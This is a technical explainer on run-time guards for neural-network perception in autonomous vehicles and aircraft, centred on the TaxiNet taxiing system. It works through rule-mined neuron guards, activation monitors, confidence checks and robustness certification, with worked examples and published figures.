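# Run-time guards built from neural network checks, and their effect on the safety of autonomous systems

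## The control loop, the perception network and the guard

A run-time guard is a safety device for machines that steer by a neural network. It tests the network on each new input while the machine is running and, if the test fails, stops the machine from acting on the network's output. The machine might then take another picture, slow down or hand over to a human. Cars that use a camera to stay in their lane and warehouse robots that avoid collisions can depend on such networks, which are sometimes wrong. A wrong output usually has the same form as a right one, so the software that uses it cannot tell them apart without an extra test.

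Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It is a good example because its analysts have published both its safety requirements and a complete small model of it. The system's perception network, which turns a sensor reading into an estimate of the system's state, is a neural network called TaxiNet. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how safe the system is with and without a guard.

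### Once round the loop

A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture of the taxiway, 360 by 200 pixels. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates two numbers from the picture. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the line in degrees. On a test set of 11,108 images, TaxiNet's estimates are off by 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on average. The controller, which is conventional software, uses the two estimates to issue one of three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position.

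Engineers call this a closed loop. A mistake in one step changes the next camera image, so errors can build on each other. They can also carry the aircraft to positions where the network performs less well. TaxiNet performs best on the centre line, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training mainly on runs where the aircraft was following it.

The aircraft is in an unsafe state if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, which puts it off the taxiway, or if it points more than 35 degrees away from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre back. The hazard probability is the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within a stated number of steps. Scaling keeps TaxiNet's outputs inside both limits, so they can never indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway, even when it has.

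To make the calculation manageable, the researchers divided the aircraft's position into five states (centre, near left, far left, near right, far right) and its heading into three (straight, left, right). This gives fifteen safe combinations, plus the unsafe states. They sorted the network's estimates into the same bands. The bands are coarse, so a small error that crosses a boundary counts as a mistake even though a larger error within a band does not.

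### Correct outputs and safe systems

A wrong output from the network does not always make the system unsafe, because the controller can give the same command for different outputs. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, but the network's output places it to the left of the line and heading right. Both the position and the heading are wrong, but the controller still commands the aircraft to go straight, as it would have with the correct output, because an aircraft on the left that is already heading back needs no correction. The controller also has the same rules for near left and far left, so confusing those two does not change the command.

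Other mistakes are dangerous. If the aircraft is far left and heading further left, and the network reports it centred and straight, the controller again commands it to go straight, and in the model the aircraft leaves the taxiway on that step. A companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), works out which wrong reports the system can tolerate in each state, so the network's output does not always have to be correct for the system to be safe.

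Correct perception is not sufficient for safety either, because a controller with one faulty rule could steer a correctly located aircraft onto the grass. The companion paper therefore first assumes perfect perception, so that any failure must come from the controller or from the way the aircraft moves. The system passed this check. Following the published rules of the five-position model by hand gives the same result. From each of the fifteen safe states, correct reports bring the aircraft back to the centre line, pointing straight, in at most four steps. So every route to an unsafe state in this model contains at least one wrong report, though a real aircraft on a wet surface may not move as the model does.

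The same structure appears in cars. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole loop in one line:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the car at step $t$ and $e$ is the environment, such as fog or low light. The perception module $h$ turns both into an observation, the controller $g$ turns the observation into a command, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state. The controller is safe when perception is perfect, but this guarantee no longer holds with the real $h$, because its output also depends on $e$. Simulations of a camera-based cruise control produced 45 scenarios in which the car broke its safety requirement.

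### Why not prove the whole loop safe?

A proof of safety would remove the need for a guard. Researchers have produced such proofs for systems with a few simple sensor readings, but they are much harder to produce for systems that use images. *Action-Guided Reachability*, a 2025 paper on vision-based systems, explains that verifying a closed loop requires every component to be open to analysis, and two of the components here are not.

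The network is hard to verify because tools that prove properties of neural networks can only handle networks of modest size, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The camera is arguably harder, because no formula predicts the pixels from an aircraft's position. Pictures taken from the same position vary with the light, and also with contrast and skid marks, as Păsăreanu notes in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) adds pavement moisture, and notes that engineers neither understand these influences well nor control them.

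One way to verify a control loop that includes a camera is to replace the camera with a generative model, a second network that draws an image for any given state, and prove properties of the resulting loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) did this in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* for an emergency braking problem with greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 of them safe and found that the other 3,464 contained a failure. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The computation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

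This is real progress, but it is not yet possible to prove the whole loop safe for full-size images from a real camera. The taxiing benchmark in the same line of research shrinks each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, or 128 numbers, while TaxiNet's full image has 216,000. More importantly, the guarantee covers the loop with the stand-in, and Akinwande and colleagues say there is no formal link between the stand-in and the real camera. They describe the vision-based problem as still largely open.

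### What a guard adds

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the network is accurate on average, whether its output on a given image should be trusted, and whether the aircraft will stay on the taxiway.

Average accuracy on a test set can mislead because it can hide large differences between conditions. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet picked the right heading state for 91.25% of images in a bright set and 53.87% in a dark one. Accuracy also varies with the aircraft's position. In the 2023 analysis, the network reported the right position state for 62% of the 11,108 test images, but this figure was 84% on the centre line and 25% in the far-left state, where a wrong turn takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

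A local check tests the network on one image and returns pass or fail without knowing the true answer. It may look at the network's confidence, at whether small changes to the image would alter the output, or at the values of neurons inside the network. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) compare such checks to a doctor questioning their own diagnosis by asking "Are these symptoms familiar?" and "Am I well rested?" Combined with records of how often the doctor was right in each case, the answers help show when to ask for a second opinion, though they do not reveal what the patient has.

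A run-time guard combines a local check made during operation with a rule for what the system does when the check fails. In the TaxiNet model, the camera takes another picture after a failed check. After ten failures in a row, the system aborts, meaning it stops relying on the network and hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. The guard uses the check's result for each image to improve the whole system's chances of staying safe.

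The idea has several sources, some of them from the same aircraft project. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform with partial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. When its engineers simulated a defect in the learned component, run-time monitors kept the system safe. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes the design, which combines several kinds of monitor and follows an existing standard for bounding the behaviour of complex systems. In 2021 Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues studied the taxiing network by itself in *Case Study: Analysis of Autonomous Center line Tracking Neural Networks* and extracted rules that describe when it works correctly and when it fails.

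Calinescu and colleagues linked checks to system safety with a method called DeepDECS, first posted in 2022. They ran one or more checks on every test input and measured the network's accuracy separately for each combination of passes and failures. They put those accuracies into a probabilistic model of a robot and used the model to design a new controller. The 2023 TaxiNet analysis instead kept the controller fixed and examined how the guard affected safety.

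### A toy example

Both analyses rest on two simple tools, illustrated here by a cart on a narrow path. All the numbers are invented. The cart is either in the middle of the path or at an edge, and a network classifies its position from a picture. The developers test the network on 100 pictures taken from each position and count how many it classifies as middle and how many as edge.

| True position | Reported "middle" | Reported "edge" |
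|---|---|---|
| Middle | 90 | 10 |
| Edge | 20 | 80 |

This table is a confusion matrix. For each true state, it counts how often the network reported each possible state. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For a cart at the edge, the probability of a wrong report is 0.2.

A controller then acts on each report. If the report is "middle", the cart goes straight on, and if it is "edge", the cart swerves. Swerving at the edge brings the cart back to the middle, but swerving in the middle takes it to an edge. Going straight on at the edge takes the cart off the path, where it stays. The cart's movement therefore follows a Markov chain, a model with a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state.

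| From | To middle | To edge | Off the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Off the path | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A cart that starts in the middle cannot leave the path in one step. To leave within two steps, it must receive two wrong reports in a row, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Repeating the calculation step by step gives a hazard probability of about 16% within ten steps. The network's average accuracy of 85% is not enough to calculate this probability, because it also depends on what the controller does with each mistake.

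Suppose the developers add a local check that passes 80 of the 100 pictures from each position. The network is wrong on 4 of the 80 passing pictures from the middle and 8 of the 80 from the edge, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5% in the middle and from 20% to 10% at the edge. When a picture fails the check, the cart stands still and takes a new one, which the model treats as a fresh draw. The probability of a hazard within two steps falls to 0.5%, and the probability within ten steps falls to about 4%.

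A worthless check could have the same pass rate. If it rejected 20 pictures from each position at random, the network would still be wrong on about 8 of the 80 middle pictures that passed and 16 of the 80 edge pictures. The probability of a hazard within ten moves would stay at 16%, and the cart would stop more often.

The value of a guard therefore depends on a hypothesis, which Păsăreanu and colleagues put forward, that the network is more likely to be accurate on inputs that pass the check and that the system is safer as a result. The definition of a check doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test the hypothesis for each guard, on the network and in the conditions where they mean to use it. For TaxiNet, it held on average. Among the images that passed, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading, and the calculated hazard probabilities fell.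 But accuracy did not rise in every case. When the aircraft was pointing left, the network reported the heading correctly for 95.7% of all images and 95.5% of those that passed.

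## Guards made from rules over neuron activations

TaxiNet's guard rejects an image if a few specific neurons inside the network take values that went with wrong outputs in the past. Păsăreanu and colleagues found these values with Prophecy, a tool that learns rules from records of a network's behaviour. Ready-made checks did not suit their work, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and partly because the researchers did not have its training data.

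### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron adds up the values from the layer before, with a weight on each, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is "on" if its value is above zero and "off" otherwise. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, observed that much of a network's logic shows in which neurons are on. Their example network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two neurons in its first hidden layer:

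$$N_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad N_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

The next layer computes $M_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.5N_1 - 0.2N_2)$ and $M_2 = \text{ReLU}(-0.5N_1 + 0.1N_2)$, and the network picks class 1 if $M_1$ is larger than $M_2$. Five inputs give these results:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | Does the network pick class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
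| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

A decision tree sorts such records one test at a time. Here it can test whether $N_1$ is on and, if so, whether $N_2$ is on. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf. The leaf for "$N_1$ on, $N_2$ off" holds two inputs, and the network assigns class 1 to both, so the leaf is pure. It gives the rule that if $N_1$ is on and $N_2$ is off, the network assigns class 1. The leaf for "both on" holds two inputs with different results, so it gives no rule.

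This rule holds for every input. If $N_2$ is zero and $N_1$ is positive, then $M_1$ is positive and $M_2$ is zero, so the network predicts class 1. A guard needs rules about errors, which are harder to confirm.

### How Prophecy mines rules about errors

To build a guard, developers ask the tree to predict whether the network's output is accurate, instead of which class it picks. The steps are otherwise the same:

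1. Run the network on a set of inputs with known true answers.
2. Record the neuron values in the chosen layers. These are usually dense layers near the output, where each neuron draws on every neuron in the layer before.
3. Label each input right or wrong, according to whether the output met a stated accuracy property.
4. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the neuron values.
5. Follow each path from the top of the tree to a pure leaf and write down its conditions as a rule.

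The 2019 version only checked whether neurons were on or off. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current tool, which can also compare a neuron's value with any threshold. The tree learner sets these thresholds by searching for the comparisons that best separate right outputs from wrong ones.

A rule's support is the number of inputs in the mining data that match its conditions. Its precision is the share of matching inputs for which its conclusion is true. Precision on the mining data is always 100% because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves.

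### The published TaxiNet rule

Păsăreanu and colleagues counted an output as wrong if it was more than 1 metre off in position or more than 5 degrees off in heading. They mined rules from 5,554 images, using the 160 neurons in TaxiNet's three dense layers. They published one of the rules for wrong outputs in full. With $N_{i,j}$ for neuron $j$ in dense layer $i$, it applies to an image if all of these conditions hold:

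$$
\begin{aligned}
&N_{1,85} \le -0.998, \quad N_{1,84} \le -0.994, \quad N_{1,15} > -0.999, \quad N_{1,51} > -0.999,\\
&-0.637 < N_{1,21} \le 1.711, \quad N_{1,70} \le 11.088, \quad N_{2,50} \le 3.31
\end{aligned}
$$

The rule involves seven neurons, six of them in the first dense layer. TaxiNet's neurons use the ELU function, which normally levels off at −1 for strongly negative sums, so the first two conditions mean that neurons 85 and 84 are practically off. The rule doesn't show what these neurons respond to in the picture. Its support is 755, which means that 755 of the mining images, or about 14%, met all the conditions. TaxiNet was wrong on every one.

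The definition of "wrong" here is so strict that TaxiNet's average errors on the 11,108 evaluation images, 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees, both exceed the limits. It also differs from the definition in the safety model, where an estimate only has to fall in the right band. In the three-position version of the model that Păsăreanu presented in a 2023 talk, a heading counts as straight between about −11.7 and 11.7 degrees. If the aircraft points exactly along the line and the network outputs 8 degrees, the estimate exceeds the 5-degree limit but falls in the right band, and the controller responds as it should. Developers could mine rules for the bands instead, which Păsăreanu and colleagues mention but did not try.

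A tree can produce many rules, some of which cover only a few images. The researchers kept the rules for wrong outputs whose support was above a threshold, but did not publish its value. A lower threshold would keep more rules and raise the guard's coverage, the share of the network's errors that it rejects. But a rule based on a few images is more likely to hold only by chance, and such rules make the guard reject good outputs.

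An image fails the check if it matches any of the selected rules. On the evaluation set, 1,983 images failed. Without them, the average error fell to 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees, which implies averages of about 1.7 metres and 14.6 degrees on the images that failed. So the rules picked out images on which TaxiNet performed badly, especially for heading, although most of its errors still passed the check.

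The check adds almost no computation, because the network already computes these neuron values on the way to its output. Testing the published rule takes eight comparisons, while passing values from a layer of 100 neurons to a dense layer of 50, as TaxiNet does, takes 5,000 multiplications. A long list of rules is slower to search, so the current version of Prophecy can store the tree itself and follow a single path through it. This cut the running time by about 70% on average for the image networks that Gopinath and colleagues timed in 2025. The guard needs access to neuron values inside the network, so it would not work with a sealed component from a supplier.

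### Why perfect precision can mislead

Developers have to measure the rule's precision again on images that were not used to find it. The tree learner found the rule by searching for conditions that fit the original images, and with enough questions a tree can separate almost any collection of right and wrong outputs, including by relying on accidents of the data. The record of 755 errors out of 755 is therefore not reliable evidence of how precise the rule will be on new images. If someone had written the rule down first and then found the same record on 755 fresh matching images, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rule is mistaken less than 0.4% of the time.

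Gopinath and colleagues published examples in 2025 that show how far a rule's precision can fall. The examples use a small network that reads handwritten digits and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions and was used here to distinguish cars from trucks. Every rule had 100% precision on the data it was mined from.

| What the rule predicts | Support | Precision on test data |
|---|---|---|
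| Network correctly reads a 5 | 4,332 | 100% |
| Network correctly reads a 2 | 917 | 94.7% |
| Network misreads a digit | 54 | 80.0% |
| CLIP is right | 277 | 67.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 21 | 36.4% |

The CLIP results are weak when compared with chance. The published figures imply a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP got 100 right and 49 wrong. Images flagged at random would therefore be errors 33% of the time, compared with 36% for images flagged by the rule for errors. The rule for correct outputs did no better than chance either. The likely reason is that the tree could choose from 263,168 neuron values per image but had only 348 images to learn from, so some neurons would separate those images by luck. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but the test figures offer little support for that view so far.

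The evidence for the TaxiNet rule is stronger, because the rule has a support of 755 and there were only 160 neurons to choose from. However, its precision on fresh images is unpublished, and the images used to mine it may overlap with those used to evaluate the guard. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the 5,554 mining images as a separate set of test inputs, but 5,554 is exactly half of 11,108, the size of the evaluation set. "Separate" could mean that the two sets are distinct, or only that the mining images are separate from the training data, in which case they could be half of the evaluation images. If the sets do overlap, the guard was partly tested on the images used to build it, and its measured benefit is probably too high.

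A mathematical proof can sometimes replace a statistical test for rules about which class a network picks. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, took 15 seconds to prove the rule for the digit 5 in a region enclosing the images that support it. For the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the rest. But a rule for a guard concerns the true answer, such as the aircraft's actual position. Nobody can write down the true position for every image a camera might take, so the prover has nothing to compare the output with, and rules about errors have to rest on statistics.

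### Rules for wrong and for right behaviour

Prophecy can also mine rules for correct outputs, and a guard could accept only the images that match one. If every leaf of the tree is pure, this guard is equivalent to one that rejects the images matching a rule for wrong outputs, because every possible image lands in either a "right" leaf or a "wrong" one.

After developers discard rules with low support, some images match no rule, and the two kinds of guard treat these images differently. A guard made from rules for wrong behaviour, like TaxiNet's, accepts them because no remaining rule links them to failure. A guard made from rules for right behaviour accepts only images that match a rule, so it rejects them. This design is more cautious and stops the machine more often.

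In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues used both kinds of rule together. At each layer, the rules voted on whether the output was right, and the majority decided. A tie counted as a failed check. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the network under test was right about 80% of the time. The guard caught 91 of the network's 1,860 errors (a coverage of 4.9%) and rejected 2.3% of the correct outputs (its false alarm rate).

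The researchers suspected that the mining data was the problem. The network made few mistakes on the images it had trained on, so there were few examples of failure to build the tree from. When they balanced right and wrong outputs in the mining data, coverage rose to 74%, but the false alarm rate rose to 18%. That is one false alarm in every five or six good images, which is a serious drawback for a guard that makes a car brake or an aircraft stop.

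Another tool, SelfChecker, did better on the same network. It estimates which class each layer's values point to and raises an alarm when most layers disagree with the final output. It caught 64% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 3%, but took about 1,350 seconds for a job that Prophecy finished in 26 seconds. On four collections of tabular data, such as bank and medical records, the two tools performed about equally well.

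Prophecy can also mine rules about what a picture contains. A rule that recognises a missing centre line would make an obvious guard for TaxiNet, which steers mainly by that line. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study from 2025, lists such rules for TaxiNet. The rule for a visible centre line matched every test image that had one, but the rule for a missing centre line matched only 12% of the images without one, so a guard built on it would miss most of them.

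### Monitors that store familiar patterns

Most conditions in the TaxiNet rule have a limit on one side only. For example, neuron 50 in the second layer must be at or below 3.31, so any lower value satisfies the condition, however unusual. Rules for correct outputs also have one-sided limits, so an image unlike anything in the data used to mine the rules can still match such a rule. Activation-pattern monitors address this more directly by storing the neuron patterns that occurred in training and rejecting any input that produces a different one.

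Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed the idea in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018). Their monitor records the state of a layer as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each neuron, and stores the strings from training images that the network classified correctly. During operation, it checks whether it has stored the string that each new image produces. Storing the strings in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure, keeps this practical for up to about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor can track just the neurons that matter most to the network's decision.

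False alarms are the main difficulty, because thirty neurons have over a billion possible on-off patterns and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. On images of German traffic signs, the strictest version of the monitor flagged about 33% of the images, but the network misclassified only about 3%, so at least nine in ten alarms were false. Looser versions also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons.

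Another type of monitor records each neuron's lowest and highest values in training and warns if any neuron leaves that range. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, covers both types and notes that machine-learning researchers have since used on-off patterns in some of the best detectors of unfamiliar inputs. As a compromise with rule mining, the monitor in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) stores patterns from both correct and incorrect decisions, so it can detect known kinds of mistakes as well as unfamiliar inputs.

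On a laboratory race track, Cheng again found that slight changes in daylight set off false alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reduced the problem by widening the stored set. For each training image, the method calculates how far every monitored neuron could move if each input value changed by up to a chosen amount, $\Delta$, and stores the resulting interval instead of a single value. The intervals are sound, meaning that they may be too wide but never too narrow.

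For example, suppose the small network from the start of this section has only one training input, (1, −1), which gives $N_1 = 2$ and $N_2 = 0$. An ordinary monitor stores the pattern "on, off". If the next input is (1.05, −1), $N_2$ rises to 0.05, the pattern becomes "on, on" and the monitor warns. With $\Delta = 0.1$, Cheng's method finds that $N_1$ can lie between 1.8 and 2.2 and $N_2$ between 0 and 0.2. Since $N_2$ could be on or off, the monitor stores both patterns and does not warn about (1.05, −1).

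This guarantees that if the monitor warns, every training input differs from the new one by more than $\Delta$ in at least one input value. However, an input that triggers no warning may still be far from the training data. In the example, the distant input (4, 3) also gives "on, on", so the widened monitor accepts it. A monitor that stores ranges would reject it, because $N_2$ is then 7. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy, since a network can be wrong on a familiar image.

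On the race track, the wider set cut false warnings from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. A false warning here is any warning given in normal conditions, whether or not the network's output was correct. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary. Some other monitors in it gave no false warnings but also rarely warned of abnormal conditions, so the false-warning rate alone is not enough to judge a monitor.

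## Guards that test confidence or local robustness

TaxiNet's guard uses rules mined from the network's mistakes, but other checks need no mined rules. A confidence check measures how strongly the network favours its answer over the alternatives, and a robustness check tests whether a small change to the input would alter the answer. Păsăreanu and colleagues name both as candidates for a run-time guard. They could not use either on the unmodified TaxiNet because both are designed for classifiers, which are networks that choose one answer from a fixed list of classes.

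### From class scores to confidence

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a warehouse robot's network sorts pictures into "clear", "person" and "shelf", and one picture gets the scores 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 unless someone changes it. The picture then gets probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest of them is the network's confidence, and the check passes the input if the confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$:

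$$\max_i p_i \ge \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, this picture passes.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 84 of every 100 outputs with 84% confidence are correct. The softmax formula does not ensure this, and modern networks tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer mistakes, and linked the problem to their size and to common training techniques without fully explaining it. Part of the reason is probably that training rewards confidence. The usual penalty for a training image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. This penalty keeps shrinking as $p$ approaches 1, so training keeps pushing scores apart even on images that the network already classifies correctly.

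Temperature scaling corrects this after training. Developers set aside some labelled images and choose the $T$ that makes the images' true classes most probable. If $T$ is 2, the robot's scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%, so the picture now fails the check. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. The method is simple but hard to beat. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes an alternative and still uses temperature scaling as the main benchmark.

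Calibration gives $\tau$ a meaning, but it does little to help the check tell right outputs from wrong ones. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the check passes an input if

$$z_1 - z_2 \ge T \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $z_1$ is the higher score. For $\tau = 0.8$, the required gap is 1.39 at $T = 1$ and 2.77 at $T = 2$. Doubling the temperature therefore has exactly the same effect as raising $\tau$ from 0.8 to 0.94. With more classes, a new temperature can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

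Calinescu and colleagues published enough data to see how well a confidence check works in practice. Their network predicts whether a mobile robot is on a collision course. They applied the check, with $\tau = 0.8$, to 49,000 test inputs.

| True situation and network's report | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision course, reported as collision | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| Collision course, reported as safe | 180 | 353 |
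| Safe course, reported as collision | 1,266 | 8,447 |
| Safe course, reported as safe | 25,095 | 8,571 |

The network was right on 95% of the inputs that passed the check and 56% of those that failed. A guard that rejected every failed input would reject 86% of the wrong outputs, but also 29% of the correct ones.

But most of the errors the check caught were safe courses reported as collisions, which only delayed the robot. Missing a real collision is the dangerous error. The network missed 9.5% of the collision courses overall and 7.3% of those that passed the check, a much smaller improvement. Confidence can also be far from the truth for a single class. Of the passing inputs that the network reported as collisions, only 65% were collisions, although its confidence was at least 80% for each one.

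### What local robustness means

Let $F(x)$ be the class that the network picks for input $x$. The network is $\varepsilon$-locally robust at $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'$$

So every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same answer as $x$. These inputs form the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$.

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on how distance is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance between two pictures is the largest change in any one pixel. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.01 each, which is far less than the change a passing cloud would make.

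Researchers developed local robustness as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that sensor noise is another reason to want it. Developers can test for robustness on their own images before deployment, but those tests don't cover the images that the camera will take later, which a check during operation can test. If the network is robust at the image it has just received, an attacker who altered that image by up to $\varepsilon$ has not changed the network's answer.

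### Proving robustness from the gap between scores

The $\varepsilon$-ball contains far too many inputs to try them all, so a check has to prove robustness in some other way. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use a limit on how fast the scores can change. A number $K_i$ is a Lipschitz bound for the score $f_i$ if

$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le K_i\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

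A change of size $\varepsilon$ then moves the score by at most $K_i\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the score of the top class $j$ falls by $K_j\varepsilon$ while a rival's score rises by $K_i\varepsilon$. The network must be robust at $x$ if the top class would still be ahead:

$$f_j(x) - f_i(x) > (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

A GloRo ("globally robust") network has this test built in. If the test fails, the network selects an extra output, which means that the answer has no certificate.

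The two-input network from the previous section picks class 1 if its output $M_1$ is larger than $M_2$. A Lipschitz bound for each output is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The first layer, which computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, stretches a change by at most 1.41, and ReLU never stretches one. The weights leading to $M_1$ (0.5 and −0.2) multiply it by at most 0.54, and those leading to $M_2$ (−0.5 and 0.1) by at most 0.51. The bounds are therefore $K_1 = 0.76$ and $K_2 = 0.72$, so an input change of size $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can close a gap of at most 0.3 × (0.76 + 0.72) = 0.44 between the two outputs.

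At the input (1, −1), $M_1$ is 1 and $M_2$ is 0. The gap of 1 exceeds 0.44, so the input passes the Lipschitz test. At (1, 0), the gap is only 0.3, so the input fails. The network is still robust there, since the nearest input with a different answer is 0.39 away, so failing the test does not show that the network lacks robustness. The input fails because the test allows for a rise in $M_2$, even though $M_2$ stays off throughout this region.

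In a deep network, the product across many layers can be enormous. Leino and colleagues calculated a bound of about ten million for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. No image could pass a test with a bound that large. Their training method therefore treats a missing certificate as an error, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. This reduced the bound to 15.8. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses the same idea, penalising the product across layers when training networks that encode data for transmission.

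This training lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.0%, and the network's output was both correct and certified on 58.4% of the test images, with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.14. A guard that accepted only certified outputs would reject 24% of the correct ones. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and the guard would reject about 3% of the correct outputs.

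In return, the test is fast. The bound stays fixed after training, so certifying a new image takes little more time than running the network. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for an older method.

The fixed bound also makes this test very similar to a confidence check. In a network with two classes, each check compares the gap between the two scores with a constant, which is $(K_1 + K_2)\varepsilon$ for the Lipschitz test and $T\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ for the confidence check. If both use the same scores, the check with the larger constant rejects every input that the other rejects, so a guard gains nothing by requiring both. Calinescu and colleagues used both (with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05) because they saw them as verifying qualitatively different properties. With more classes, each check can reject inputs that the other accepts.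 The same can happen with only two classes if the robustness check examines the network's behaviour around the particular input.

### A cascade of checkers on one network

The false result at (1, 0) matters for a machine that must brake or call a pilot whenever a check fails. Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, reduce such results by running up to three checkers in order of cost:

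1. A Lipschitz test tries to prove that the network is robust at the input. If it succeeds, the input passes.
2. Otherwise, a search tries to find a nearby input with a different answer. It takes small steps in whatever direction most weakens the current answer, and stays within the $\varepsilon$-ball. If it finds such an input, the check fails.
3. If the search finds nothing, an exact solver settles the matter one way or the other.

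In the small network, again with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the input (1, −1) passes the Lipschitz test. The input (1, 0.3) does not, and a search soon reaches (1, 0.5), where the network no longer picks class 1, so the check fails. The input (1, 0) is harder to check because the Lipschitz test cannot prove robustness and no counterexample exists for the search to find.

The exact solver uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear once each neuron's state, on or off, is fixed. Everywhere within 0.3 of (1, 0), both first-layer neurons are on, so $M_1$ is computed from the sum $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2$, which stays above 0.07, while $M_2$ stays at zero. The network therefore predicts class 1 throughout the region, and the input passes. The solver had to check only one combination of neuron states here, but $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$, so the solver runs last.

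Mangal and Păsăreanu tried the cascade on two small networks trained with the GloRo method, using Marabou as the exact solver. One network had 112 hidden neurons and recognized handwritten digits. The other had 196 and estimated how alert a driver was from measurements such as eye movement, heart rate and the car's speed.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Proved by Lipschitz test | Disproved by search | Settled by exact solver | Undecided |
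|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver alertness | 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
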